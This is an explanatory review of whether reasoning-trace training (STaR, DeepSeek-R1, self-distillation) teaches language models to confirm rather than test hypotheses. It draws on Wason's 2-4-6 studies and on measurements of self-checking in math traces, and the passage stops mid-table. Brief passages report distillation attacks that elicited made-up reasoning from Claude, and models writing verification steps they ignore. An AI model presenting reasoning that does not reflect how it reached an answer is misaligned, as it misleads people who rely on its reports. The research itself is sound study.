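# Do chain-of-thought training traces teach models to confirm rather than test hypotheses?

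## How reasoning traces are produced, selected and used in training

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes while it works towards an answer. Developers collect these traces and train models on them because models that write out their working solve more problems in mathematics, programming and science than models that answer at once. This training may also encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to favour one's own hypothesis when seeking or weighing evidence, beyond what the evidence warrants. If most training traces support a first guess, a model trained on them might learn to look more for reasons why its first idea is right than for ways in which it could be wrong.

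The Chinese company DeepSeek included one of its training traces in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on the reasoning model of that name. The problem is to find the one positive integer n that makes a certain minimum, S, a whole number. The trace derives S = √(n⁴ + 289) and continues: "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps." It repeats the derivation without finding an error, then factors 289 as 1 × 289 to get n = 12. Before concluding, it substitutes 12 into the formula and gets 145, a whole number. It also mentions the possibility of other solutions but rules them out because the problem specifies only one.

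Every check in this trace confirms the result being checked. Putting 12 back into the formula would have exposed a mistake in the factoring, but not one in the formula itself. A single published example is weak evidence about the hundreds of thousands that DeepSeek did not publish, but it does illustrate the kind of text that the concern is about.

### Learning from written text

The usual way to train on traces is supervised fine-tuning. A developer takes a model that has already learned to predict text in general and trains it further on questions paired with traces. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a trace made of tokens t₁ to t_T, training lowers the sum

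−Σ log p(tᵢ | question, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

which is small when the model gives high probability to each token that actually came next. In this sum a "wait" counts for as much as an equation. Nothing in it separates a check that could have failed from a check that was bound to pass.

People wrote the earliest traces. In *STaR* (short for "Self-Taught Reasoner"), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) noted that paying people to write out reasoning is expensive, and that templates that generate it automatically work only where someone already knows a general solution. People who write solutions also usually know the answer before they start, and they leave out the dead ends. Ordinary instruction data has the same gap. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) found a median of zero correction words, such as "wait" or "however", per example in several public sets, compared with 170 in a large set of traces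 from a reasoning model.

### Keeping the attempts that end right

Zelikman and colleagues trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on reasoning traces it wrote itself. They started with questions that had answers but no working. With ten worked examples in its prompt, the model wrote reasoning and an answer for each question. The researchers discarded every attempt whose final answer was wrong and fine-tuned the original model on the rest. The improved model then produced the next batch, and they repeated the loop until accuracy stopped rising. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge with five options per question, GPT-J scored 36.6% with only worked examples in its prompt and 68.8% after the loop. It scored 60.0% when fine-tuned to answer without reasoning.

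Zelikman and colleagues state openly that the filter assumes reasoning that reaches the right answer is better than reasoning that does not. This is nearly true for addition, because a slip in the working almost always makes the sum wrong. The assumption is much weaker for a five-option question, since a blind guess is right one time in five. Among the traces with correct answers, the researchers found circular ones that gave no argument for the step that needed one: the answer must have some property, this option has that property, therefore this option is the answer.

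Questions that the model always gets wrong contribute nothing to this loop. For those questions, the researchers added a step called rationalization, in which they marked the correct option in the prompt, asked the model for reasoning that leads to it, and deleted the mark before training. In their example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct. The model wrote that the answer should be a place that holds groceries before checkout, and that of the options a grocery cart makes the most sense. In the training data, this reasoning appears to have led to the answer, although the model was given the answer first. The ordinary loop samples a rationale r from p(r | x), where x is the question, and rationalization samples it from p(r | x, y), where y is the answer.

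A rationalized trace is written to reach a conclusion fixed beforehand, so it cannot test that conclusion and may plausibly teach motivated reasoning. Yet adding these traces did not reduce accuracy in *STaR*. Accuracy rose from 68.8% to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model thirty times larger, and from 10.1% to 10.7% on grade-school mathematics. However, rationalized traces covered only 8.5% of the training questions in CommonsenseQA and 0.5% in the mathematics set.

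Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied self-distillation, a modern method related to rationalization, in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* Distillation means fine-tuning one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, in this case a full solution. They ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 100 hard mathematics problems and counted its uses of ten words that signal uncertainty, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check". The model used these words 182.5 times on average when it worked unaided and 8.8 times when it was given the solution. Its traces also shrank from about 13,000 tokens to about 1,900.

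The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 traces of one kind or the other, all with correct answers.

| Fine-tuning data | AIME 2024 (competition problems) | MATH500 (easier problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| 800 correct traces written unaided | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| 800 correct traces written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 65.5% |

So correct traces can do serious harm, and the harm depends on how the teacher reached the answer. It is less clear which feature of the traces causes it. The guided traces were both short and confident, so the student may have performed worse because it learned to reason less, rather than because it learned to express less uncertainty. The effect is also not universal. Kim and colleagues also report that, in chemistry, a related method shortened the traces and raised the scores.

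Rationalization may already be used in commercial training. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that accounts the company traced to DeepSeek asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. That would be rationalization at scale, except that nobody needs to know whether the response was right.

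### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Fine-tuning trains a model to copy existing traces. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own traces, and an automatic check on the final answer determines the reward. OpenAI said in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced its o1 model, that reinforcement learning had taught the model to refine its chain of thought. OpenAI gave few details of the training, but DeepSeek published a recipe for this kind of reinforcement learning.

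For a model called R1-Zero, DeepSeek began with a general text model and no example traces at all. The prompt required reasoning first, between markers, and then an answer. The model made 16 attempts at each question. A program compared each final answer in mathematics with the reference and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, with a separate reward for keeping to the format. Leaving the format aside, each attempt then received a score relative to its group:

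Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces grew longer, and the model re-checked its work and explored alternatives more often, with a sudden jump in its use of "wait". Nobody had fine-tuned it on examples of this behaviour.

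R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek therefore first fine-tuned R1 on a few thousand tidied traces, with a preference for reasoning that "incorporates reflection and verification". Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a conversational first person, and a language model rewrote the rest using these as examples. *DeepSeek-R1* says the aim was mainly to improve users' experience, and acknowledges the risk that this style earns more trust than it deserves. Some of the checking in R1's traces may therefore be there because readers like it.

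After a round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek sampled several responses to each question in a large set and kept only the correct ones. It also dropped traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It then fine-tuned the next version of the model on the remaining 600,000 or so reasoning traces and about 200,000 examples of other kinds. It also distilled several smaller models and released their weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo among later models built on much the same recipe.

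### Whether the filter earns its place

There is little evidence that discarding traces with wrong answers helps. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022), an early distillation study, compared traces with correct answers to a stricter selection that people had picked for sound reasoning. On a test about dates, student models trained on the looser selection did 5 to 11% better, apparently because they had more examples.

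Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, tested whether to filter answers at all. They generated 63,200 answers with DeepSeek-R1, applied one filter at a time, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 31,600 of the answers that passed. When trained on answers to mathematics questions, the model averaged 64.8% on mathematics benchmarks with a random half of the answers, 61.4% with a half that another language model had verified, and 65.6% with all 63,200. No filter clearly beat keeping every answer in any subject, so the final set of 1.2 million examples is unfiltered by answer and still contains wrong traces.

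Guha and colleagues also found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although it is the weaker model on average. This suggests that the correctness of the answer is only part of what a student learns from a trace. But they measured benchmark scores, so their experiments don't show whether a student trained on unfiltered traces checks its work differently from one trained on filtered traces.

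### What selection removes

Filtering traces by their final answers keeps those in which the model successfully corrects a mistake. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts. In 80, the first answer is right and a re-check confirms it. In 2, the first answer is wrong and the re-check corrects it. In the other 18, the first answer is wrong and the re-check fails to correct it. The filter removes those 18 and keeps the other 82, including both corrections. A gain of 2 correct answers per 100 attempts is roughly in line with *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which found that everything after the first candidate answer added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points to accuracy in mathematics.

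| | All 100 attempts | The 82 kept |
|---|---|---|
| Right at once, then confirmed | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong, then repaired | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong, then confirmed | 18 | 0 |
| Confirmed answers that are right | 80 of 98 (82%) | 80 of 80 (100%) |

The filter keeps both repairs, and their share rises slightly, from 2% to 2.4%. It removes every case in which trusting the first answer was a mistake. Answers that passed their re-check are wrong almost one time in five in the raw set, but never in the kept set.

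This does not make the filter harmful, because the 18 failures are traces in which a poor check passed a wrong answer, and a student that copied them would copy the poor check too. But each failure also marks a point where more doubt would have helped, and the filter deletes it without putting a better continuation in its place. Some researchers have tried training on traces that contain both the mistake and the recovery. It would take an experiment to find out whether the filter makes a student model trust its first answers more.

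Reinforcement learning treats the same 100 attempts differently. If they all answer one question, the mean reward is 0.82 and the standard deviation 0.38, so each of the 82 right attempts scores +0.47 and each of the 18 failures −2.13. An attempt that fails because the model trusted a wrong answer is therefore penalised heavily. But an attempt that finds and repairs an error scores the same as a lucky first guess followed by an empty check. Training encourages real checking only indirectly, because real checks lead to right answers more often.

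The example also shows why the share of errors caught is a better measure of re-checking than the rate of agreement. The re-checks agreed with the first answer 98 times out of 100, but even a perfect checker would have agreed 80 times, because 80 of the first answers were right. Of the 20 wrong answers, the re-checks caught 2.

### Three activities and three claims

"Confirming" a hypothesis can refer to how someone chooses tests, weighs results or justifies a conclusion. For example, a programmer who suspects that dates in February make a program crash might test another February date or one in March. If the March date also crashes, she might drop her idea or explain the crash away. She then has to justify her conclusion to colleagues, and she can write an excellent justification even if she tested the conclusion badly.

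Traces in mathematics rarely involve choosing what evidence to gather, since there are no results to collect from the outside world. Re-checking mostly means weighing work already done. Rationalization only gives a model practice in justifying an answer it has been given. Part of the evidence for *STaR* also concerned only justification. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 online participants which rationales best justified the answer, and the participants were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's rationales above those it had written before training. This comparison did not measure how well either model searches for an answer it does not yet have.

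The worry that reasoning traces teach models to confirm rather than test hypotheses combines three claims, each of which can be true without the others. Prevalence is the claim that the traces mostly support a first guess. Counting can establish this if it accounts for how often the first guess was right. Transfer is the claim that training on such traces passes the habit on. Finding the habit in a trained model doesn't establish transfer, because the model may have learned it earlier, from human writing in its pretraining data. A convincing experiment changes the traces or the reward, holds the rest fixed, and looks for a change in behaviour. Harm is the claim that the habit makes models worse at finding the truth. Testing this requires tasks where first guesses are often wrong, because a model whose first guesses are usually right loses little by sticking to them, apart from the compute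 used to generate the extra text.

Frontier laboratories do not publish their training traces, so the models that matter most are the hardest to examine. OpenAI chose not to show users o1's raw chain of thought, partly for competitive advantage. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, developers using its current models can obtain at most a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and train further. Even these models are rarely released with their training data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave DeepSeek 32 points out of 100 and Alibaba 26. DeepSeek printed only two of its roughly 600,000 selected reasoning traces.

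## Wason's 2-4-6 experiment and what it does and does not show

An experiment in Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, shaped much of psychologists' thinking about confirmation bias in people. Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. The students had to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, or triples. After each triple, Wason told them whether it fitted.

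The students could choose any triples, and they wrote down a reason for each. Wason asked them to use as few triples as possible and to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If the rule was wrong, he told them so and the session continued, for up to 45 minutes.

The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude". Six students announced it correctly on their first try. Another 22 first announced a wrong rule, most often "increasing by twos", and one never announced a rule. By the end, 21 of the 29 students had found the rule.

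### One student's game

Wason printed the records of six students. The one below comes from a 19-year-old in her first year, who took 17 minutes.

| Triple | Her reason | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | Two added each time | Yes |
| 14, 16, 18 | Even numbers in order of magnitude | Yes |
| 20, 22, 24 | Same reason | Yes |
| 1, 3, 5 | Two added to the preceding number | Yes |
| *Announces: start anywhere and add two each time* | | *Wrong* |
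| 2, 6, 10 | The middle number is the mean of the others | Yes |
| 1, 50, 99 | Same reason | Yes |
| *Announces: the middle number is the mean of the others* | | *Wrong* |
| 3, 10, 17 | Seven added each time | Yes |
| 0, 3, 6 | Three added each time | Yes |
| *Announces: neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount* | | *Wrong* |
| 12, 8, 4 | The same number subtracted each time | No |
| *Announces: add the same number each time* | | *Wrong* |
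| 1, 4, 9 | Any three numbers in order of magnitude | Yes |
| *Announces: any three numbers in order of magnitude* | | *Right* |

Her first four triples all go up by two, so none of them could have shown her that going up by two was unnecessary. The triple 2-6-10 would have shown it, but she tried it only after Wason had rejected her rule. Her next three rules are nearly the same rule in different words. Wason saw this in other students too, and compared it to magical thinking, in which people blame a failed spell on its wording.

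The single "no", for 12-8-4, showed her that order matters. It didn't rule out "add the same number each time", because that rule also predicts a "no" for 12-8-4. A hypothesis that is too narrow can be refuted only by a triple that breaks it and still gets a "yes", as her last triple, 1-4-9, did.

### What Wason measured

To measure how far each student tried to eliminate hypotheses, Wason compared each reason a student gave with the triple it accompanied and with every later triple. The I:C ratio is the number of triples incompatible with the reasons divided by the number compatible. It averaged 1.79 for the six students who were right first time and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong. The six also tried more triples before announcing an answer, with a mean of 8.0 against 3.7. On average, 21% of their triples broke the rule, compared with 4% for the others.

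These differences are large, but they come from a comparison with only six people, and the ratio rises when a student changes her mind as well as when she tries to refute a hypothesis. One of the six, a 25-year-old in her third year, gave "even numbers increasing in two's" as her reason for 8-10-12. None of her seven later triples fits that description, so this one reason contributes one compatible triple and seven incompatible ones to her ratio. But all nine of her triples fit the reasons she wrote beside them, so her high ratio may reflect how readily she moved on to new ideas.

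Another of Wason's counts looks more like evidence of confirmation bias. Of the 31 triples that students tried right after hearing that their rule was wrong, 16 still fitted that rule. Some of these may have tested another feature, such as order, but probably not all of them did. The students had no reason to want the rule to be "increasing by twos", so this is not the motivated reasoning that the psychologist Ziva Kunda later studied.

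Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs when a problem does not look scientific. Most later debate has been about whether the students' choice of triples supports this conclusion.

### A positive test is not a biased test

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that psychologists had often mistaken a sensible habit for a bias. People mostly use positive tests, which try cases that should fit the rule if the current hypothesis is true, rather than negative tests, which try cases that should not. Klayman and Ha called this habit the positive test strategy.

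Either kind of test can produce a falsifying result, one that contradicts the hypothesis. A positive test does so when the answer is "no", and a negative test does so when the answer is "yes". Whether this can happen depends on which of five possible relations holds between the hypothesis, H, and the true rule, R. In the table, H is always "increasing by twos".

| Relation | Example of R | Can a positive test falsify H? | Can a negative test falsify H? |
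|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Increasing by twos | No | No |
| H narrower than R | Increasing numbers | No | Yes: 2-4-7 gets a "yes" |
| H broader than R | Consecutive even numbers | Yes: 1-3-5 gets a "no" | No |
| Overlapping | Three even numbers | Yes: 1-3-5 gets a "no" | Yes: 4-6-2 gets a "yes" |
| Disjoint | Decreasing numbers | Yes, every time | Yes: 6-4-2 gets a "yes" |

Wason's task puts most people in the second row. In everyday life people can be in any row and usually don't know which. Klayman and Ha describe a manufacturer who believes that television commercials are the way to sell a product. If any visual medium would work, the manufacturer can't discover the mistake by running more television commercials and has to try something expected to fail, such as a magazine advertisement. But if only prime-time television works, the manufacturer can discover the mistake only by running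 television commercials outside prime time and seeing them fail.

"Trying to disconfirm" a hypothesis can mean testing cases that it says will not fit the rule, or testing the cases most likely to prove it wrong. Philosophers of science such as Karl Popper recommended the second. The two approaches are the same in Wason's task, but Klayman and Ha showed that they often differ in other tasks.

### When positive tests find more errors

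Suppose H and R each cover a share p of all possible cases, and let d be the share that fits H but not R. Then a share p − d fits both, so the share that fits R but not H is also d.

A positive test picks a case from H, which has size p. The test falsifies H if the case lies in the part outside R, which has size d:

P(falsified by a positive test) = d / p.

A negative test picks a case from outside H, a region of size 1 − p. It falsifies H if the case belongs to R after all, and those cases also have size d:

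P(falsified by a negative test) = d / (1 − p).

The first probability is (1 − p)/p times the second, so positive tests find errors more often whenever p is below one half, however good the hypothesis is.

If p = 0.1 and d = 0.04, then out of 1,000 cases, 100 fit H, 100 fit R, and 60 fit both. Of the 100 cases that fit H, 40 do not fit R, so a positive test has a 0.40 chance of exposing the error. Of the 900 cases that do not fit H, 40 fit R, so a negative test has only a 0.044 chance. On average, it would take about 23 negative tests to get one falsifying result, compared with two or three positive tests.

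Klayman and Ha argued that most hypotheses people care about concern a minority of cases. Schizophrenia, for example, affects less than 1% of people. To check a theory about who develops it, it makes more sense to examine people who would be at risk if the theory were true than to look for cases among everyone else.

The derivation assumes that the tester picks cases at random within each region and cares only about how often a test falsifies the hypothesis. A tester may also care about the kind of error. Someone hiring staff worries most about people who seemed competent but were not, and only positive tests find those. A doctor screening for a dangerous infection worries more about missing infected people, and can find them only by checking those who tested negative. The chance of falsification also leaves out what the tester learns when the hypothesis survives. Expected information gain,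 covered in a later section, includes this.

### Why the habit fails on 2-4-6

Wason's rule looks at first like a case where positive tests should do well. Klayman and Ha noted that only about one triple in six is in increasing order, so p is well below one half. What fails is the assumption that H and R are about the same size. Their general formula, for an H of size h and an R of size r, is

P₊ = 1 − r/h + P₋ × (1 − h)/h,

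where P₊ and P₋ are the chances that a positive and a negative test falsify H. When h equals r, the first two terms cancel and the earlier result returns. When H is much smaller than R, r/h is large and pulls P₊ down, to zero if H lies wholly inside R.

With whole numbers from 1 to 100, there are 1,000,000 possible triples. Of these, 161,700 are increasing and 96 increase by twos. All 96 are also increasing, so a positive test of "increasing by twos" can never show that this hypothesis is wrong. A negative test chosen at random has about a 16% chance of exposing the error. A well-chosen one, such as 2-4-7, is certain to expose it because the numbers increase, but not by twos.

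The narrow first guess is also reasonable. If Wason had drawn his example at random from the triples that fit the rule, the chance of drawing 2-4-6 would have been 1 in 96 under "increasing by twos" and 1 in 161,700 under "increasing numbers", so the example would favour the narrower rule by a factor of nearly 1,700. But Wason chose the example deliberately. Gale and Ball (2005), in *Contrast-Class Cues and Dual Goal Facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 Task*, describe an experiment by Van der Henst and others that led participants to believe the regularities in the example had arisen by chance. Those participants were less prone to overly narrow hypotheses.

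*Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) describes a 2001 experiment by Rossi and others that changed the relation between H and R. They made the rule "decreasing numbers" and presented 2-4-6 as a triple that broke it. Participants often guessed "ascending odd numbers" and tried triples such as 3-5-7. These were positive tests, as in Wason's experiment, but here the answer was "no". More than half of the participants found the rule at their first attempt. This supports Klayman and Ha's view that positive tests work well enough when they can fail.

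A count of positive tests in a reasoning trace therefore cannot establish confirmation bias. A model that tries only cases its hypothesis predicts may be stuck if its first guesses tend to be too narrow, but otherwise it may be testing efficiently. How the model responds to a falsifying result is better evidence of whether it is biased.

### Two rules instead of one

Tweney, Doherty and colleagues (1980) tested ways to improve performance on 2-4-6 in four experiments. In the first, they told participants to seek disconfirming evidence, which should have helped if people failed because they did not try to refute their ideas. The participants readily sought such evidence but were no more efficient at finding the rule. Introducing disconfirmation later, once participants held a strong hypothesis, did not help either. Teaching participants to consider several hypotheses at each step made their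 performance worse.

In the fourth experiment, participants had to find two rules. Triples that fitted the first, such as 2-4-6, were called DAX, and triples that fitted the second were called MED. DAX was Wason's rule and MED covered every other triple, so "MED" carried the same information as "does not fit". Yet 60% of participants found the rule at their first announcement, compared with about 20% in the standard task (Skelton and Tweney, 2003, *Multiple Goal Facilitation in a Rule Discovery Task*).

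Asking people to find a second rule helps even without the invented names DAX and MED. Skelton and Tweney asked 30 people to find either one rule or two, where the second rule covered the triples that did not fit the first. They used no labels, and success rose from 33% with one rule to 80% with two. Gale and Ball (2006), in *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2–4–6 task*, likewise found that a second rule helped whether they called the categories DAX and MED or "fits" and "does not fit".

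One explanation, from Wharton, Cheng and Wickens (1993), is that people still use positive tests but now have two hypotheses to use them on. Suppose someone believes that DAX triples rise by equal steps and MED triples by unequal steps. She tries 2-4-7 as a positive test of her MED hypothesis, but it is also a negative test of her DAX hypothesis. The answer, "DAX", refutes both, even though she did not set out to disprove her DAX hypothesis.

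Klayman and Ha's account of the DAX/MED task fits this well, since participants tried even fewer triples that they expected to fall outside the rule they were testing. But the explanation also implies that successful participants should try more rising triples with unequal steps, which Gale and Ball (2005) did not find.

In their experiment, 43 first-year students did the DAX/MED task with exactly ten triples each. Everyone saw 2-4-6 as an example of DAX. One group also saw 6-4-2 as an example of MED, and the other saw 4-4-4.

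| MED example | Found the DAX rule | Tried at least one descending triple |
|---|---|---|
| 6-4-2 | 17 of 23 (74%) | 23 of 23 |
| 4-4-4 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 10 of 20 |

None of the ten students who never tried a descending triple found the rule. Gale and Ball argue that a descending triple makes people notice that 2-4-6 ascends, which they had overlooked because it was so obvious. The group that saw 4-4-4 noticed a different contrast, and some of them announced that DAX meant "three different numbers".

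The comparison between the groups is good evidence that the example matters, though 6-4-2 nearly gives the answer away. The link with descending triples is weaker evidence of causation, because a student who already suspects that order matters will naturally try one.

### Thinking in opposites

Branchini and colleagues tried to teach a method that people could use without a helpful example. In 2023, training people to think in opposites had seemed to help, but they had compared it only with no training. In 2025, they added a third group to test whether looking closely at the example was enough. They randomly assigned 180 people to three groups of 60 and allowed each person three announcements.

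One group learned to list the properties of the example one at a time, name the opposite of each, and try a triple with the opposite property. The numbers in 2-4-6 are even, for example, so a participant might try 1-3-5. The answer is "yes", so the numbers don't have to be even. The numbers are also equally spaced, so the participant might try 2-4-9, and another "yes" shows that the spacing doesn't matter. Finally, the numbers ascend, so the participant might try 6-4-2, which gets a "no". Another group learned to list the properties and try triples that had them. The last group had no training.

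| Group | Found the rule within three announcements |
|---|---|
| Opposites | 78% |
| Properties only | 38% |
| No training | 37% |

The opposites group gained most of its advantage at the first announcement. It took longer than the untrained group to reach correct solutions, but it tried fewer triples before each announcement. Its triples repeated the same idea less often, and more of them were in descending order.

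The gain is large, but the instructions differed in more than the mention of opposites. The training sheet for the opposites group explained that if a triple with the opposite property still fits the rule, the property is irrelevant. The other sheet contained only instructions to ask whether a property was crucial and then try a triple that had it, which is a positive test. So the experiment compares a short lesson in controlled testing with advice that cannot work on this task. It shows that people can learn the lesson quickly, but not that the mention of opposites caused the gain.

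### Doubt or variety?

Neither remedy seems to work by making people doubt their hypotheses. Tweney and colleagues got people to seek disconfirmation and saw no benefit. This may be because people who want to refute a hypothesis still don't know which triple will do it. In *Rational Hypothesis-Testing Strategies in a Rule Discovery Task*, Vallee-Tourangeau and New (1998) give the example of someone who believes the rule is "even numbers increasing by two" and could try to refute it with 6-4-2 or 1-7-23. Both are negative tests, but only 1-7-23 gets the "yes" that refutes the hypothesis.

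Vallee-Tourangeau and New also got people to explore more widely without asking them to doubt anything. They gave 62 undergraduates the 2-4-6 task as a story about mixing three chemicals. In one version, the aim was to kill plague rats, and triples that fitted the rule killed them. In the other, the aim was to cure elephant calves of a parasite, but triples that fitted the rule killed the calves, so participants wanted triples that broke it. Participants in the calf version tried 12.3 triples on average, compared with 7.5 in the rat version, and 62% of their triples broke the rule, compared with 33%. Sixteen of 31 found the rule, compared with 8 of 31 in the rat version.

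More tests and more varied tests could explain that result, but not all the others. Branchini's opposites group did better while testing fewer triples. In Gale and Ball's 2005 experiment, everyone tried ten triples, and the students who found the rule used no greater variety than those who did not. But they tried more descending triples, an average of 3.8 compared with 1.4.

This is odd, because a descending triple cannot refute "increasing by twos". The answer is "no" under both that rule and the true one. Only a rising triple with unequal steps can rule out "increasing by equal steps", and the 21 successful students tried an average of 0.71 of those. At least six of them must have tried none, and they announced the right rule when everything they had seen also fit the equal-steps rule.

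The DAX/MED task thus produced more right answers partly by bringing the right hypothesis to mind, and some students then accepted it on no better evidence than Wason's students had for theirs. The opposites training may work in a similar way, since it increased descending triples but did not significantly change how often people varied the spacing. When researchers try the same remedies on language models, a higher success rate on 2-4-6 therefore need not mean better testing.

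People may also be better at refuting hypotheses than Wason's task suggests. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989) found that students consistently tried to disconfirm a hypothesis when their only job was to assess it. When they also had to come up with the hypothesis, they tried out alternatives to it instead.

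## Mathematical traces: does re-checking change the answer?

A model solving a mathematics problem can usually only re-check its own work, whereas Wason's students could try a triple and learn whether it fitted the rule. Kang and colleagues counted how often re-checking changes the answer, which bears on prevalence. They then trained models on traces with more or less re-checking, which bears on transfer.

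### Finding the answers inside a trace

Kang and colleagues gave five sets of problems to eight open-weight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. They collected 3,427 traces from each model: 32 attempts at each of 60 problems from the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025, four attempts at each of 83 problems from the easier AMC competition, and one attempt at each of 675 olympiad problems and 500 problems from Math500, the easiest set.

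Another language model then read every trace line by line and marked each line that gave a candidate answer. A line counted if it answered the question or left only a trivial step to reach the answer. For example, if the problem asks for the remainder when N is divided by 1,000, the line "N = 2016" gives the candidate 16. The marking model did not have to judge whether a candidate was right. People checked 426 of the marked candidates and accepted 94%.

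A reflection is the text between one candidate answer and the next. A program sorted the reflections into five types by comparing each candidate with the correct answer.

| Candidate before | Candidate after | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Right | Corrective |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | None |
| Right | Wrong | None |

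Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and in most cases fewer than 2% were corrective. The text after the first candidate took up 17 to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and produced the gain of 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points mentioned earlier. The models also re-checked more on easier problems. Qwen3-8B, for example, gave 6.9 candidates per trace on Math500 and 3.7 on the harder AIME 2025.

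A corrective share below 2% reveals little by itself. The marking model had instructions to record every restatement of an answer, so "m + n = 38" followed by "therefore the answer is 38" counts as a confirmatory reflection even if nothing was checked in between. Models also keep repeating an answer after correcting it. Suppose a model writes 100 traces with six candidate answers each, gets the first candidate right in 80 of them, and corrects the other 20 at the first re-check. Only 20 of its 500 reflections, or 4%, are corrective, even though it fixed every error. A model that never fixed any would score 0%, just four percentage points lower.

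### Severe and empty checks

The first candidate was right in 62 to 89% of traces, depending on the model, and keeping a right answer after checking it is not a bias. A check tests an answer only if it would have failed had the answer been wrong.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with a problem that asks for the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves remainder 2. The model multiplied 4 × 6 × 8 to get 192 but incorrectly gave the remainder as 1. When asked to look for an error, it replaced the 8 with its remainder, 1, before multiplying, and got 4 × 6 × 1 = 24, which leaves the correct remainder of 3.

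Solving the problem by another route is a severe check because it would probably produce a different answer if the first one were wrong, whereas rereading the line about 192 and agreeing with it is an empty check because it would pass whether the answer was right or wrong. If the model's first answer had been 3, both checks would have passed, and Kang and colleagues would have coded both as right to right.

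Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, worked out how much a check must discriminate to be useful. In their framework, a model labels each of its own steps as right or wrong and tries again when it rejects one. Let μ be the chance that a step is right, e₊ the chance that the check accepts a wrong step, and e₋ the chance that it rejects a right one. If the model keeps trying until a step passes, the chance that the accepted step is right is

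μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊].

This is higher than μ whenever right steps pass more often than wrong ones (e₊ + e₋ < 1). Yu and colleagues proved that the same condition holds for longer chains of steps. The table shows the result for μ = 0.8 and e₋ = 0.02.

| Wrong steps that pass the check | All steps that pass | Accuracy after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 98% (an empty check) | 98% | 80.0% |
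| 90% | 96% | 81.3% |
| 50% | 88% | 88.7% |
| 10% (a severe check) | 80% | 97.5% |

Even the severe check passes 80% of steps. The gains Kang and colleagues measured are closest to those in the row where the check misses nine in ten errors. But the formula assumes that each new try is as likely to succeed as the last, and a model that does not know how to solve a problem may notice its mistake and then make another.

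A researcher can identify empty checks directly by planting an error and seeing whether the model uses the check. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly changed the numbers in the earlier steps of a trace, left a verification step intact, and made the model answer immediately. The model sometimes followed the verification step back to the right answer, but sometimes ignored it and gave a wrong answer.

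Zhao and colleagues turned this into a score for any step. They measured how much altering the step changes the probability of the model's original answer, once with the earlier steps intact and once with them altered, then averaged the sizes of the two changes. On MATH, a set of school competition problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a model with around a trillion parameters, and nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. Most of these low-scoring steps were calculations rather than checks, so the percentages do not measure how many checks have almost no effect on the answer, but they do show that a model can write a correct check without using it.

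### How often a wrong answer survives

Kang and colleagues do not report what share of the eight models' wrong first answers were still wrong at the end, but we can estimate it from their accuracy figures. Qwen3-8B was right 81.2% of the time at its first candidate answer and 84.7% at the end, so re-checking raised its accuracy by 3.5 points out of a possible 18.8, or 19%. For the other seven models, the figure is between 7% and 17%. The models actually corrected a somewhat larger share of their wrong first answers, because these net figures also count right answers that they changed to wrong ones, but most wrong first answers were still wrong at the end.

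The averages hide a large difference between easy and hard problems. The table gives the net share of wrong first answers that were repaired, calculated the same way.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Olympiad problems | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 4% | 3% | 19% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2% | 9% | 28% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 9% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −3% | 2% | 13% | 38% |

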